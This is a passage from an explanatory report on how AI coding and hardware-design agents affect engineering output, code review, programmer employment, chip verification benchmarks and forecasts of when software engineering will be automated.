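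The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. The last column adds all three gains to the developer's original output.

| What the developer produces | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three |
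|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they could not issue them. The first row probably exaggerates the gain in work done, since AI can write wordier code to do the same thing. But the gains keep shrinking below that row, from a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases.

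The rises in commits and releases may both be partly due to timing, because programmers often take up a new tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool with no AI in it, and found commits 23% higher in the long run. An error of that size would explain little of the 109% rise in commits but could explain most of the 30% rise in releases. On the other hand, the release count could understate the gain, because a team that releases every month may put twice as much into each release. The gain also depends on the tool or on who uses it. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex.

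The last stage is use of the software. The same researchers counted new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has multiplied on Apple's and Chrome's stores, risen less on Google's and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps finds almost no users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, downloads and user reviews did not keep pace with the number of apps. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

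### Why the gains shrink

Each stage combines the output of the stage before with some human work, and the two are bad substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when extra code can't make up for missing human work at all, and rises as it becomes easier to replace one with the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate a value of 0.25. In the standard formula, that gives

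*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the work arriving from the stage before, *H* is the human effort at this stage and *Y* is what comes out. The equal weights are only for illustration. Start with everything at 1. If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 21%. If *X* becomes infinite, *Y* rises by 26%. Pass the 21% on to another stage of the same kind and only 9% is left. So at such a stage, most of what automated coding can deliver arrives with the first doubling, and further progress in coding adds very little unless the human part gets faster too.

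Researchers have observed this in code review. At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. People coped partly by reviewing a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review may also be declining in public projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

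Integration, or fitting new code into an existing program, is harder in old programs. He et al. found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain they could not distinguish from zero. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern fits METR's first trial, where the projects were large and mature.

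Neither study measured how long people spent deciding what to build. App store data hint that this step may limit delivery, because anybody can now produce an app quickly, yet the apps people want have not become more common. Demand is another limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumer apps compete for a roughly fixed amount of attention, while companies still have many processes that software could take over. The research on GitHub and the app stores leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, so the gains from AI could be larger there than these figures suggest.

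It is also unclear whether the gains at each stage grow because people learn to use AI or because the models improve. At the company, the effect of adoption rose from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine, which suggests learning. Among the earliest users of Claude Code on GitHub, commits levelled off for months and then rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the better model was responsible. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes and could not, because a made-up model release in August 2025 had as large an apparent effect as the real ones. If learning matters more, each company would need several quarters to catch up with the technology, but if the models matter more, the next one should raise output almost as soon as it is released.

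### Could agents take over deciding and delivering?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, a division that would explain most of this. They name three bottlenecks: choosing and specifying what to build, checking the result and taking responsibility for it, and understanding the program and the business well enough to do both. They think making execution instant and perfect would now change little. They compare the future of execution to operating a crane, with agents doing the heavy lifting and an engineer keeping control.

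Their main statistical support is the GitHub research, which they summarise as eight times as much code and 30% more releases. The eightfold figure is for interactive agents alone, which raised releases by only 20%, so a like-for-like comparison shows a wider gap and strengthens their case. They also cite logged sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in what programmers saved. The programmers had volunteered to be logged, so the figure may not be typical.

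People who expect full automation reply that agents will take over reviewing and specifying as well. They already have some evidence on reviewing. Within a year, one company handed much of its checking to machines, and late in that period it let AI approve some pull requests by itself. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones did not rise. That measure is crude and would miss outages, security holes and code that slowly becomes unmanageable, but the result suggests that part of software delivery can move to AI quite quickly.

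Narayanan and Kapoor answer that societies can choose to keep people accountable through law, liability and professional norms. That is true, but a company with a long queue of unreviewed code chose otherwise, at least in part. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping critical code without testing and understanding it would be reckless. That argument depends on AI's current capability, so better models could weaken it, and it is hard to reconcile with their view that capability isn't what protects this layer.

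Their argument about deciding is harder to test. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, they say, every competitor can use it to do so, so the decision stops being an advantage and people's judgement moves up to the next level. This may well be true, but it means that no decision AI learns to make can count against the theory. It also leaves open how many people the next level needs. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. If that is a fair reading, AI could take over decisions even at the top level.

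The evidence so far on deciding what to build supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because agents are still worst at working out what somebody wants and which project is worth doing. Their account describes 2026 well and explains why a tenfold gain in coding has not produced close to a tenfold gain in software. It is less convincing as a forecast for the next ten or twenty years, because review is already moving to machines and their case for the remaining layers rests partly on the faults of today's agents.

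### What has happened to programmers' jobs?

Software employment in the United States is still growing, but Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that since the release of ChatGPT it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate covers a broad group of jobs that use coding skills, and it can't include people who left to work for themselves.

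Younger workers have done much worse. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 20% since 2024, according to Stanford research reported by International Business Times. But job advertisements have started to recover. The job site Indeed's index of American software postings peaked at 233.8 in 2022, fell to 61.1 in May 2025 and was back at 78.1 in October 2026. Agents are a poor explanation for the slump, because most of the fall came before they could reliably finish even an hour-long task, and postings have risen while agents have improved fastest. A better explanation for much of the fall is that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped.

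The job sites Indeed and Glassdoor also found that postings for senior staff have risen 19% since January 2022, while entry-level postings have fallen about 4%. These figures probably cover all occupations, given that software postings remain far below their 2022 peak. If so, the drop in entry-level postings isn't limited to programming.

The reasons employers give for job cuts vary with the audience. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons companies give when they announce cuts. From January to October 2026, companies blamed AI for 121,401 planned cuts across all industries, about 20% of the total and more than twice the number for all of 2025. The monthly count fell from a peak of 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, although AI did not become less capable over the summer.

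Companies rarely give the same explanation in legal filings. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices, or 0.2%. The two counts cover different places and periods, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. Companies may under-report AI in filings that could cause them trouble, and they have reasons to over-report it in public. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than financial problems.

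Some companies that attributed layoffs to AI had other reasons to cut jobs. The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026 and credited AI, but its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. Other companies do cut jobs because of AI, but mostly because of what they expect it to do. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said their companies had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had done so because of AI already in use.

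None of these figures can show how many programming jobs AI has taken. The reasons companies give for layoffs are partly public relations, and not every job advertisement leads to a hire. The fall in employment among young developers is the most suggestive evidence, but when companies stop hiring for any reason, beginners suffer first because they are looking for a first job. Layoffs are probably the wrong measure anyway. Firing people is expensive and loses the knowledge that makes agents useful, so a company that needs fewer programmers can wait for some to leave and not replace them. A better test would compare hiring at similar companies that adopted agents at different times, much as He and colleagues compared developers.

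## How much hardware design can AI do?

AI agents do best when a computer can check their work within minutes. Among physical products, digital chips come closest to this, because engineers describe them in code and simulate them long before a factory makes one. Engineers start with a specification, write the chip's logic in a hardware description language, verify that the logic meets the specification, and turn it into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. They then send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. AI tools now work at every stage before tape-out, but much better at some than at others.

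### Specification and circuit code

The startup Verkor's paper *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how an agent took a processor from specification to layout. The agent received a 219-word specification and produced several versions of the complete design within 12 hours. The specification set the processor's general structure, a target clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz and a maximum average of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction.

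Without that last limit, the agent sometimes designed a processor that was much slower whenever a program branched. With it, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests to check whether it had met the target. An experienced designer would have cared about branches without being told. Krishna and colleagues conclude that such systems will still need experienced architects to guide them.

The finished design reached 1.48 gigahertz in simulation. At 1.6 gigahertz, each signal has 625 picoseconds to get through its logic before the next clock tick, and the slowest signal needed about 676. The agent struggled with this kind of problem. Hardware code looks like an ordinary program, but its lines describe circuits that all work at the same time. The underlying models sometimes treated it as a sequence of steps, and in one case the agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster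 circuit. The agent corrected such mistakes using timing reports from the design software, which took extra work. Krishna and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data.

Benchmark scores for hardware code are mostly old. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced 783 human-written problems in Verilog, a common hardware description language. No model passed more than 34% of the code-generation problems, although agents had reached 94% on an earlier, easier benchmark. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of only an hour, so 34% is a baseline from mid-2025 and a poor guide to what today's models can do. In March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) still described the scores of leading models as relatively low. It also noted that nobody seemed to have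 run the benchmark as its designers intended, with agents that could use a simulator.

### Analogue circuits

Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio, need a different kind of design work. After engineers draw the circuit, they must choose the dimensions of its transistors. This job, called sizing, is slow because a small change to one transistor can disrupt the whole circuit.

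*AUTOSIZER* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) splits the job of choosing a circuit's dimensions between a language model and ordinary optimisation software. The model reads the circuit, judges which dimensions matter most and picks a narrow range for each. For one amplifier, this cut 6,561 possible combinations to 80. The optimiser then tries combinations in a circuit simulator, and the model uses the results to widen or narrow the ranges.

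The system met the specification in every trial on 24 circuits. On the hardest group, six other methods succeeded in 25% to 80% of trials. The system also needed fewer simulations to find its best design there, about 64 on average, compared with 107 to 171 for the others. The language model's analysis of the circuit seems to matter. When the researchers removed that step but still let the model narrow the search, the designs were worse than when it did not narrow the search at all.

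These are good results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025. But Yu and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and reimplemented three of the rival methods. Their test also stops before layout, where wires add unwanted capacitance that can change how an analogue circuit behaves.

### Verification

Verification takes roughly half of the time on a chip project, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. The study summarises a survey of 604 people by Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group. To verify a chip, engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated chip and compares its outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that computes what the chip should output. An agent doing this work has to write the tests itself, whereas an agent fixing a software bug can often rely on tests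 that somebody else wrote.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li et al., 2026) gave agents 95 verification jobs. The agents saw the specification and the design's inputs and outputs, but not its code. To succeed, a testbench had to accept the correct design and catch all ten bugs the researchers had planted in copies of it. It also had to exercise at least 90% of the design on each of four measures, and its reference model had to predict every output correctly.

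The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of the 95 jobs, or 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. Astra's testbenches nearly always ran, and 90 of them accepted the correct design. They caught 86% of the planted bugs on average, but caught all ten on only 56% of the jobs.

Qian and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts from an earlier round and attributed 35 to insufficient testing. In one, the design was a network filter that should accept only packets carrying a particular code. The agent tested it with many wrong codes, but none that differed from the right one only in the last binary digit, so a filter that ignored that digit would have passed.

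The benchmark is strict. The agents got no scores while they worked, whereas engineers normally watch these measures closely. But even without the 90% requirement, Astra's success rate would be at most 56%, because it missed at least one bug on each of the other jobs.

Astra got 21% of the jobs right and took about 16 minutes on each. Nineteen experts spent three months building the benchmark, which comes to at most about 13 working days per job, including the time they spent planting bugs and writing the scoring rules. An agent that fast would be worth using even at that success rate if somebody could tell which answers were right. Qian and colleagues could tell because they already had the correct design and ten known bugs, but a company with a new chip has neither.

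Extra tools help agents considerably. In *AgentDV* (2026), Claude could not produce a usable test environment alone, but with a purpose-built verification system, an average of 81% of its tests passed across nine designs. It did well on a serial port and a timer, but only 55% of its tests passed on two encryption circuits. The pass rate is a poor measure of verification, though. On one design, 73% of Qwen's tests passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, yet Claude's tests exercised more of the circuit.

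Companies use AI widely in verification, but rarely for all of it. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of respondents use it beyond trials, while only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The main uses are debugging and writing tests. Siemens (2026) sells agents that plan and run verification, and stresses that people can keep control of critical decisions.

### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

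AI has a longer record in layout, because software can measure whether a layout is smaller, faster or uses less power. By 2024 the software companies Cadence and Synopsys had announced hundreds of chips completed with their AI tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Those tools searched for better ways to implement designs that engineers had already settled. Agents can now also run the layout software. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes one agent that verifies a chip's code and another that turns it into a layout using open-source tools.

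Researchers have disputed for years how well Google's AI method for chip layout works. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, with results similar to or better than those of human experts. In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software generally did at least as well. Google replied that the group had skipped the pre-training on earlier chips that the method depends on. *Nature* reviewed the paper and in 2024 did not retract it, but added an addendum.

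Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the method, by then named AlphaChip, had helped lay out three generations of Google's AI chips. Tom's Hardware writes that Google has published no detailed update since. Neither side has changed its position, and outsiders can't settle the dispute because Google's best evidence comes from chips whose designs are private. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that it is useful, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

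### Chips that agents are said to have designed

Companies have presented several chips as largely the work of AI. All the performance figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

| Design | What people did | How far it has got | Performance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore (Verkor) | Wrote the 219-word specification | Layout, tested in simulation | 1.48 gigahertz, about as fast as a budget laptop processor from 2011 |
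| Redwood (Architect Labs) | Two architects wrote the specification | Runs on a reprogrammable chip | 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia module |
| Frostbite (Architect Labs) | Chose the programs it should run well | Layout, tested in simulation | 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing processor |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI) | Designed the architecture | Taped out after nine months | Three arithmetic circuits 10% to 56% better than human designs |

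Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that VerCore's layout uses a university design kit that imitates a modern manufacturing process. This means no factory could make the chip as it stands.

Redwood's advantage is a projection. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), on iXBT, reports that the design produced 12.1 tokens (short pieces of text) a second with a small language model on the reprogrammable chip, while Nvidia's module produced 28. Architect Labs expects 49 tokens a second from a manufactured version. That is about four times the measured speed, so the chip would have to run at about 1,000 megahertz instead of 250 if its speed rises in proportion to its clock rate. This is plausible for a dedicated chip, but the layout might not reach that clock rate.

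Frostbite shows how that can happen. Early estimates put its clock rate at 800 megahertz, but the final layout reached 500, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. On programs that Architect Labs had not used to tune the design, Frostbite had 3.83 times the performance per watt of a comparison processor, down from 6.02 times on the others. The company says it can't legally name that processor, so nobody else can repeat the test.

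Jalapeño is the most convincing of the four as a product, because OpenAI has sent it to a factory, but it is the least autonomous. People designed the architecture, and AI helped turn it into circuits and optimise them. It went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which is fast. Krishna and colleagues say a new leading-edge chip normally takes 18 to 36 months, but they count until the chip reaches the market, which is later than tape-out.

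The academic paper *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) makes a more modest claim that is easier to trust. It reports that agents improved a simple processor and tested their changes on a real reprogrammable chip. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

### What a failed chip costs

Fabrication is the first stage where an agent can't simply try again. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars. They give no source, and Verkor benefits if chip design looks expensive. Tape-outs on older processes cost far less.

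Custom chips usually need more than one manufacturing run. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first manufactured version worked well enough to avoid another run. The share was 14.4% in 2024, and Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 24% for 2022 and 32% for 2020. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports that Harry Foster, who leads the research at Siemens, warned against blaming any single cause. Chips now contain more processors and depend more on the software that runs on them. The decline began before AI agents could do this work, so they can't have started it, but the wide use of AI in verification has not reversed it.

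A failed software test is much cheaper and quicker to repeat than a failed chip. At the company that set out to double its output, a whole pull request used about $20 of AI. Even if repeating a failed test cost that much, a failed chip that cost $20 million would be a million times as expensive. If the failed chip also took three months, that would be about 8,000 times as long as Astra's 16-minute verification job.

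These ratios determine how much checking is worthwhile. An extra check that lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $200,000 to the chip company (1% of $20 million) and 20 cents to the software team. That is why chip companies spend half their time on verification, and why a testbench that catches 86% of bugs isn't good enough for them. The gap can be smaller, because engineers can sometimes repair a chip by changing only its upper wiring layers, or work around the fault in software. A software bug that reaches users can also cost millions.

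### Machines and plants

Mechanical engineers start with a CAD (computer-aided design) model, an exact digital record of a part's geometry. A language model can create one by writing a script that draws an outline, gives it thickness and cuts holes in it. Software can then check that the result is a closed solid, but not that it is the shape needed for, say, a hospital pump.

Software finds the stresses in a part by dividing it into thousands of small elements and solving the balance of forces between them. An agent can set up and run this calculation, but it must decide what loads the part will carry and how the neighbouring parts will hold it. A beam with an evenly spread load sags five times as far if its ends can pivot as it does if they are rigidly clamped, and real bolted joints fall somewhere in between. The software solves either version without reporting an error, so a wrong assumption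 produces a precise but wrong answer. Heat analysis has the same problem, because the result depends on how well the parts touch.

The drawing that goes to the workshop also gives tolerances, the errors allowed in each dimension. A plate's bending stiffness rises with the cube of its thickness, so a 2-millimetre plate made 0.1 millimetres too thin loses about 14% of its stiffness. Parts with tighter tolerances cost more to make. The right tolerance depends on what the part does and which machines the workshop has, and the CAD model usually records neither.

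*AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on another routine job, writing the input file for SAM, a simulation code that calculates how coolant and heat move through a nuclear reactor. An analyst can spend days or weeks gathering the dimensions, materials and operating conditions for one model from reports, diagrams and spreadsheets.

The agent looks up SAM's manuals, extracts the data and lists it in a readable file, which an expert can correct before the agent writes the final input. The researchers tested it on four cases of increasing difficulty, from a single pipe of liquid sodium to the main loop of an experimental molten-salt reactor, and all four models ran. The agent used every value it got from spreadsheets and extracted about 88% of the expected values from the text of PDF documents. It marked missing values and its own assumptions, but in the hardest case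 people had to supply extra data.

Abulawi and colleagues checked whether the models behaved as expected, for example whether the coolant warmed up in the core and cooled down in the heat exchanger. A model can pass that test with a wrong pipe diameter. In a safety analysis, such an error could make a reactor look safer than it is, so expert review of the data is essential.

Few such systems are in regular use. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 publications on agents in industry, including factories and energy systems as well as engineering design. They classed 75% of the systems as prototypes or in early validation, and found evidence of deployment for only 9.1%. The most common problems developers reported were agents that failed outside the case they were built for, unstable or invented output, scarce data and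 slow responses.

### Why hardware lags behind software

Software teams usually keep their product as text in one shared place, with a record of every change and automatic tests. Agents can work on it directly, and benchmarks such as SWE-bench draw on these records of changes. A machine's design is harder for agents to work on because it is spread across CAD files in proprietary formats, drawings, spreadsheets, suppliers' catalogues and emails, and a change in one doesn't automatically update the others. Proxima Fusion describes the same obstacle in its work on stellarators.

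The data is also scarce and mostly private. SAM is a closed code, so general language models have been trained on little of its input format, and Abulawi and colleagues had to supply the manuals. Most of the best examples belong to established companies. Nvidia trains models on its own circuit code and engineering records, which the companies that sell design software can't see. The first highly capable hardware agents will therefore probably work inside large companies with long archives, and startups will probably have to build up their own records first.

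Better organisation can fix both of these problems. Simulation is harder to fix because every simulation leaves something out. Architect Labs' agents tested ideas for Frostbite on a simplified model that ran about 200 times faster than a simulation of the full circuit. At first, the model's power estimates were off by nearly 250% in the worst case. An automated process corrected the model until it agreed with the detailed design to within 5%, which let the agents try 58 ideas and keep 37.

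That correction was possible because a more detailed simulation existed to compare against. Chip companies can trust their detailed simulations because factories have repeatedly measured the same kinds of transistor. A designer of a new pump has much less data to rely on. Agents will therefore probably automate hardware design fastest for products whose physics engineers have already measured thoroughly, and more slowly for new ones.

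### Could robots shorten the cycle?

Even if an AI agent could design hardware perfectly, the hardware would still have to be made and tested. Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, expects robots to take over large sections of factory work within five to ten years (Nolan, 2025, *Physical AI robots will automate 'large sections' of factory work*). His reason is that a general-purpose robot can switch tasks with new instructions, while a traditional factory robot does only one. Arm sells designs for the kind of chips such robots would need, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast. Still, prototypes require this flexibility, because a workshop may make only one of each and spend much of its time setting up the machines.

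Suppose one build-test cycle for a pump takes two weeks of design, six weeks of ordering and machining, and four weeks on a test bench. Instant design would cut the cycle from twelve weeks to ten. If robots also halved the time for ordering and machining, it would fall to seven. The four weeks of testing would remain, because an endurance test has to run the pump for a long time. Engineers could learn more from each cycle by testing several pumps at once, if they could afford the extra pumps.

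## When do forecasters expect most engineering to be automated?

Nearly every forecast that gives a date for automated engineering is about software, because it is the only field of engineering where researchers have several years of measurements to extrapolate from. The forecasts range from 2027 to beyond 2100, and much of that spread comes from differences in what forecasters count as automation.

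### Extending the time-horizon trend

A simple forecast assumes that time horizons will keep doubling. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon could in principle take on a year of someone's work as a single task. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 2,000 hours after

*d* × log₂(2,000/*h*) months.

In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, seven doublings short of a work-year. Seven doublings would take about 20 months at METR's rate since 2024 (one every 89 days), 28 months at one every four months, which is close to METR's rate since 2023, and 49 months at the seven-month rate in METR's original paper. The model's 80% horizon was only about 4 hours, nine doublings short of a work-year. Nine doublings would take about 26, 36 and 63 months at the same three rates.

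Both calculations start from METR's test tasks. Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI, 16 minutes at 80% success, is a much lower starting point.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | One every 89 days | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 16 hours in March 2026 | 7 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| METR's tests, 80% success: 4 hours in March 2026 | 9 | spring 2028 | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
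| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 13 | late 2029 | early 2031 | spring 2034 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to replacing employees, who know their own work far better than METR's testers know the test tasks. The fast columns are also hardest to believe in that row. Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend predict.

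The table assumes that the trend will hold and that a long test task resembles a job. Unlike METR's tasks, an engineer's year includes changes of plan, other people's mistakes and work that nobody can score. An agent that succeeds at only half of year-long tasks may also fail after months of work. But automation could come sooner than the table suggests, because most of an engineer's year consists of much shorter tasks. If somebody can divide the work and hand it over piece by piece, as in the Bun port, agents can do most of it long before their horizon reaches a year.

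### Forecasts of automated coding

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed forecasts. Its Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this milestone and still employ engineers who make its AI agents more productive.

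In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the median forecast of the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings of the horizon, or about six months if it doubles every four months, and no measurement can show whether three years or one is the right requirement.

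By August the group had lost some confidence in horizons as a yardstick. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now *u*, doubles in this sense every *d* months, and must reach *U*, the wait is

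*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling every 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching that would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which implies spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, because it is the weaker of the two results from METR's second trial of AI tools. Using that value moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in April 2026. Combined with the 3.5-month doubling time that Lifland and colleagues derive from the company's surveys, that estimate would give a date of spring 2027. Those surveys are poor evidence of a trend, because the earlier one reported the median answer of 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one reported a geometric mean. Self-reports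 were also unreliable in METR's first trial.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmark scores. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because the same three people chose the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also share one model of how fast AI capability will grow, so an error in it would shift all three dates together.

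Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered both to allow for factors it leaves out. All of the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back.

Forecast dates moved again in November, after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all of the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Such an AI could take over AI research, including choosing experiments. Eli Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is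 somewhat less likely than not, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Lifland may have been right to move his median by three years after one report, but a forecast this sensitive to new evidence is imprecise and can move back just as far.

OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast. It aims to build an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In October its agents still failed about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

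### Forecasts of wider automation

Broader definitions produce much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when an AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's median probability that it happens by 2100 was 80%, so the dates would be later without that assumption.

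This definition requires AI to excel at everything from law to music, so one occupation that is hard to automate would delay the date. Software engineering, where agents are strongest, should be automated earlier. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November, gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises their disagreement as one about the near future. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that rapid AI self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil expects robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed within a year, so his estimate for full automation probably covers physical work too.

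AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave 2116 as the 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that is better than people at every task could do every job. The wording of the question changed the date by 69 years, which is more than the gap between most forecasters. The survey is also old, and its date for the task question was already 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022.

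| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Does it cover hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 | No |
| Halstead, August 2026 | The same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Design, but not building or testing |
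| OpenAI | An AI researcher that advances deep learning | Target of March 2028 | No |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 or 2050, if before 2100 | Design, but not building or testing |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people in every task | 50% by 2047 | Yes |
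| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | Yes |

None of these forecasts is specifically about hardware engineering. The broad ones include it along with everything else, and the AI Futures Project's model omits the automation of hardware research, even for AI chips. Lifland and Halstead add a rough allowance for it afterwards, when they estimate how fast AI will advance once coding is automated.

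American employment projections look like a contrary forecast. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that computer and mathematical occupations will grow 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, about twice as fast as employment overall. It expects fewer programmers, but Wagedex's *software developers*, a web page based on Bureau data, lists 5.7% growth for software testers. The Bureau's previous projection for software developers was 16% growth from 2024 to 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

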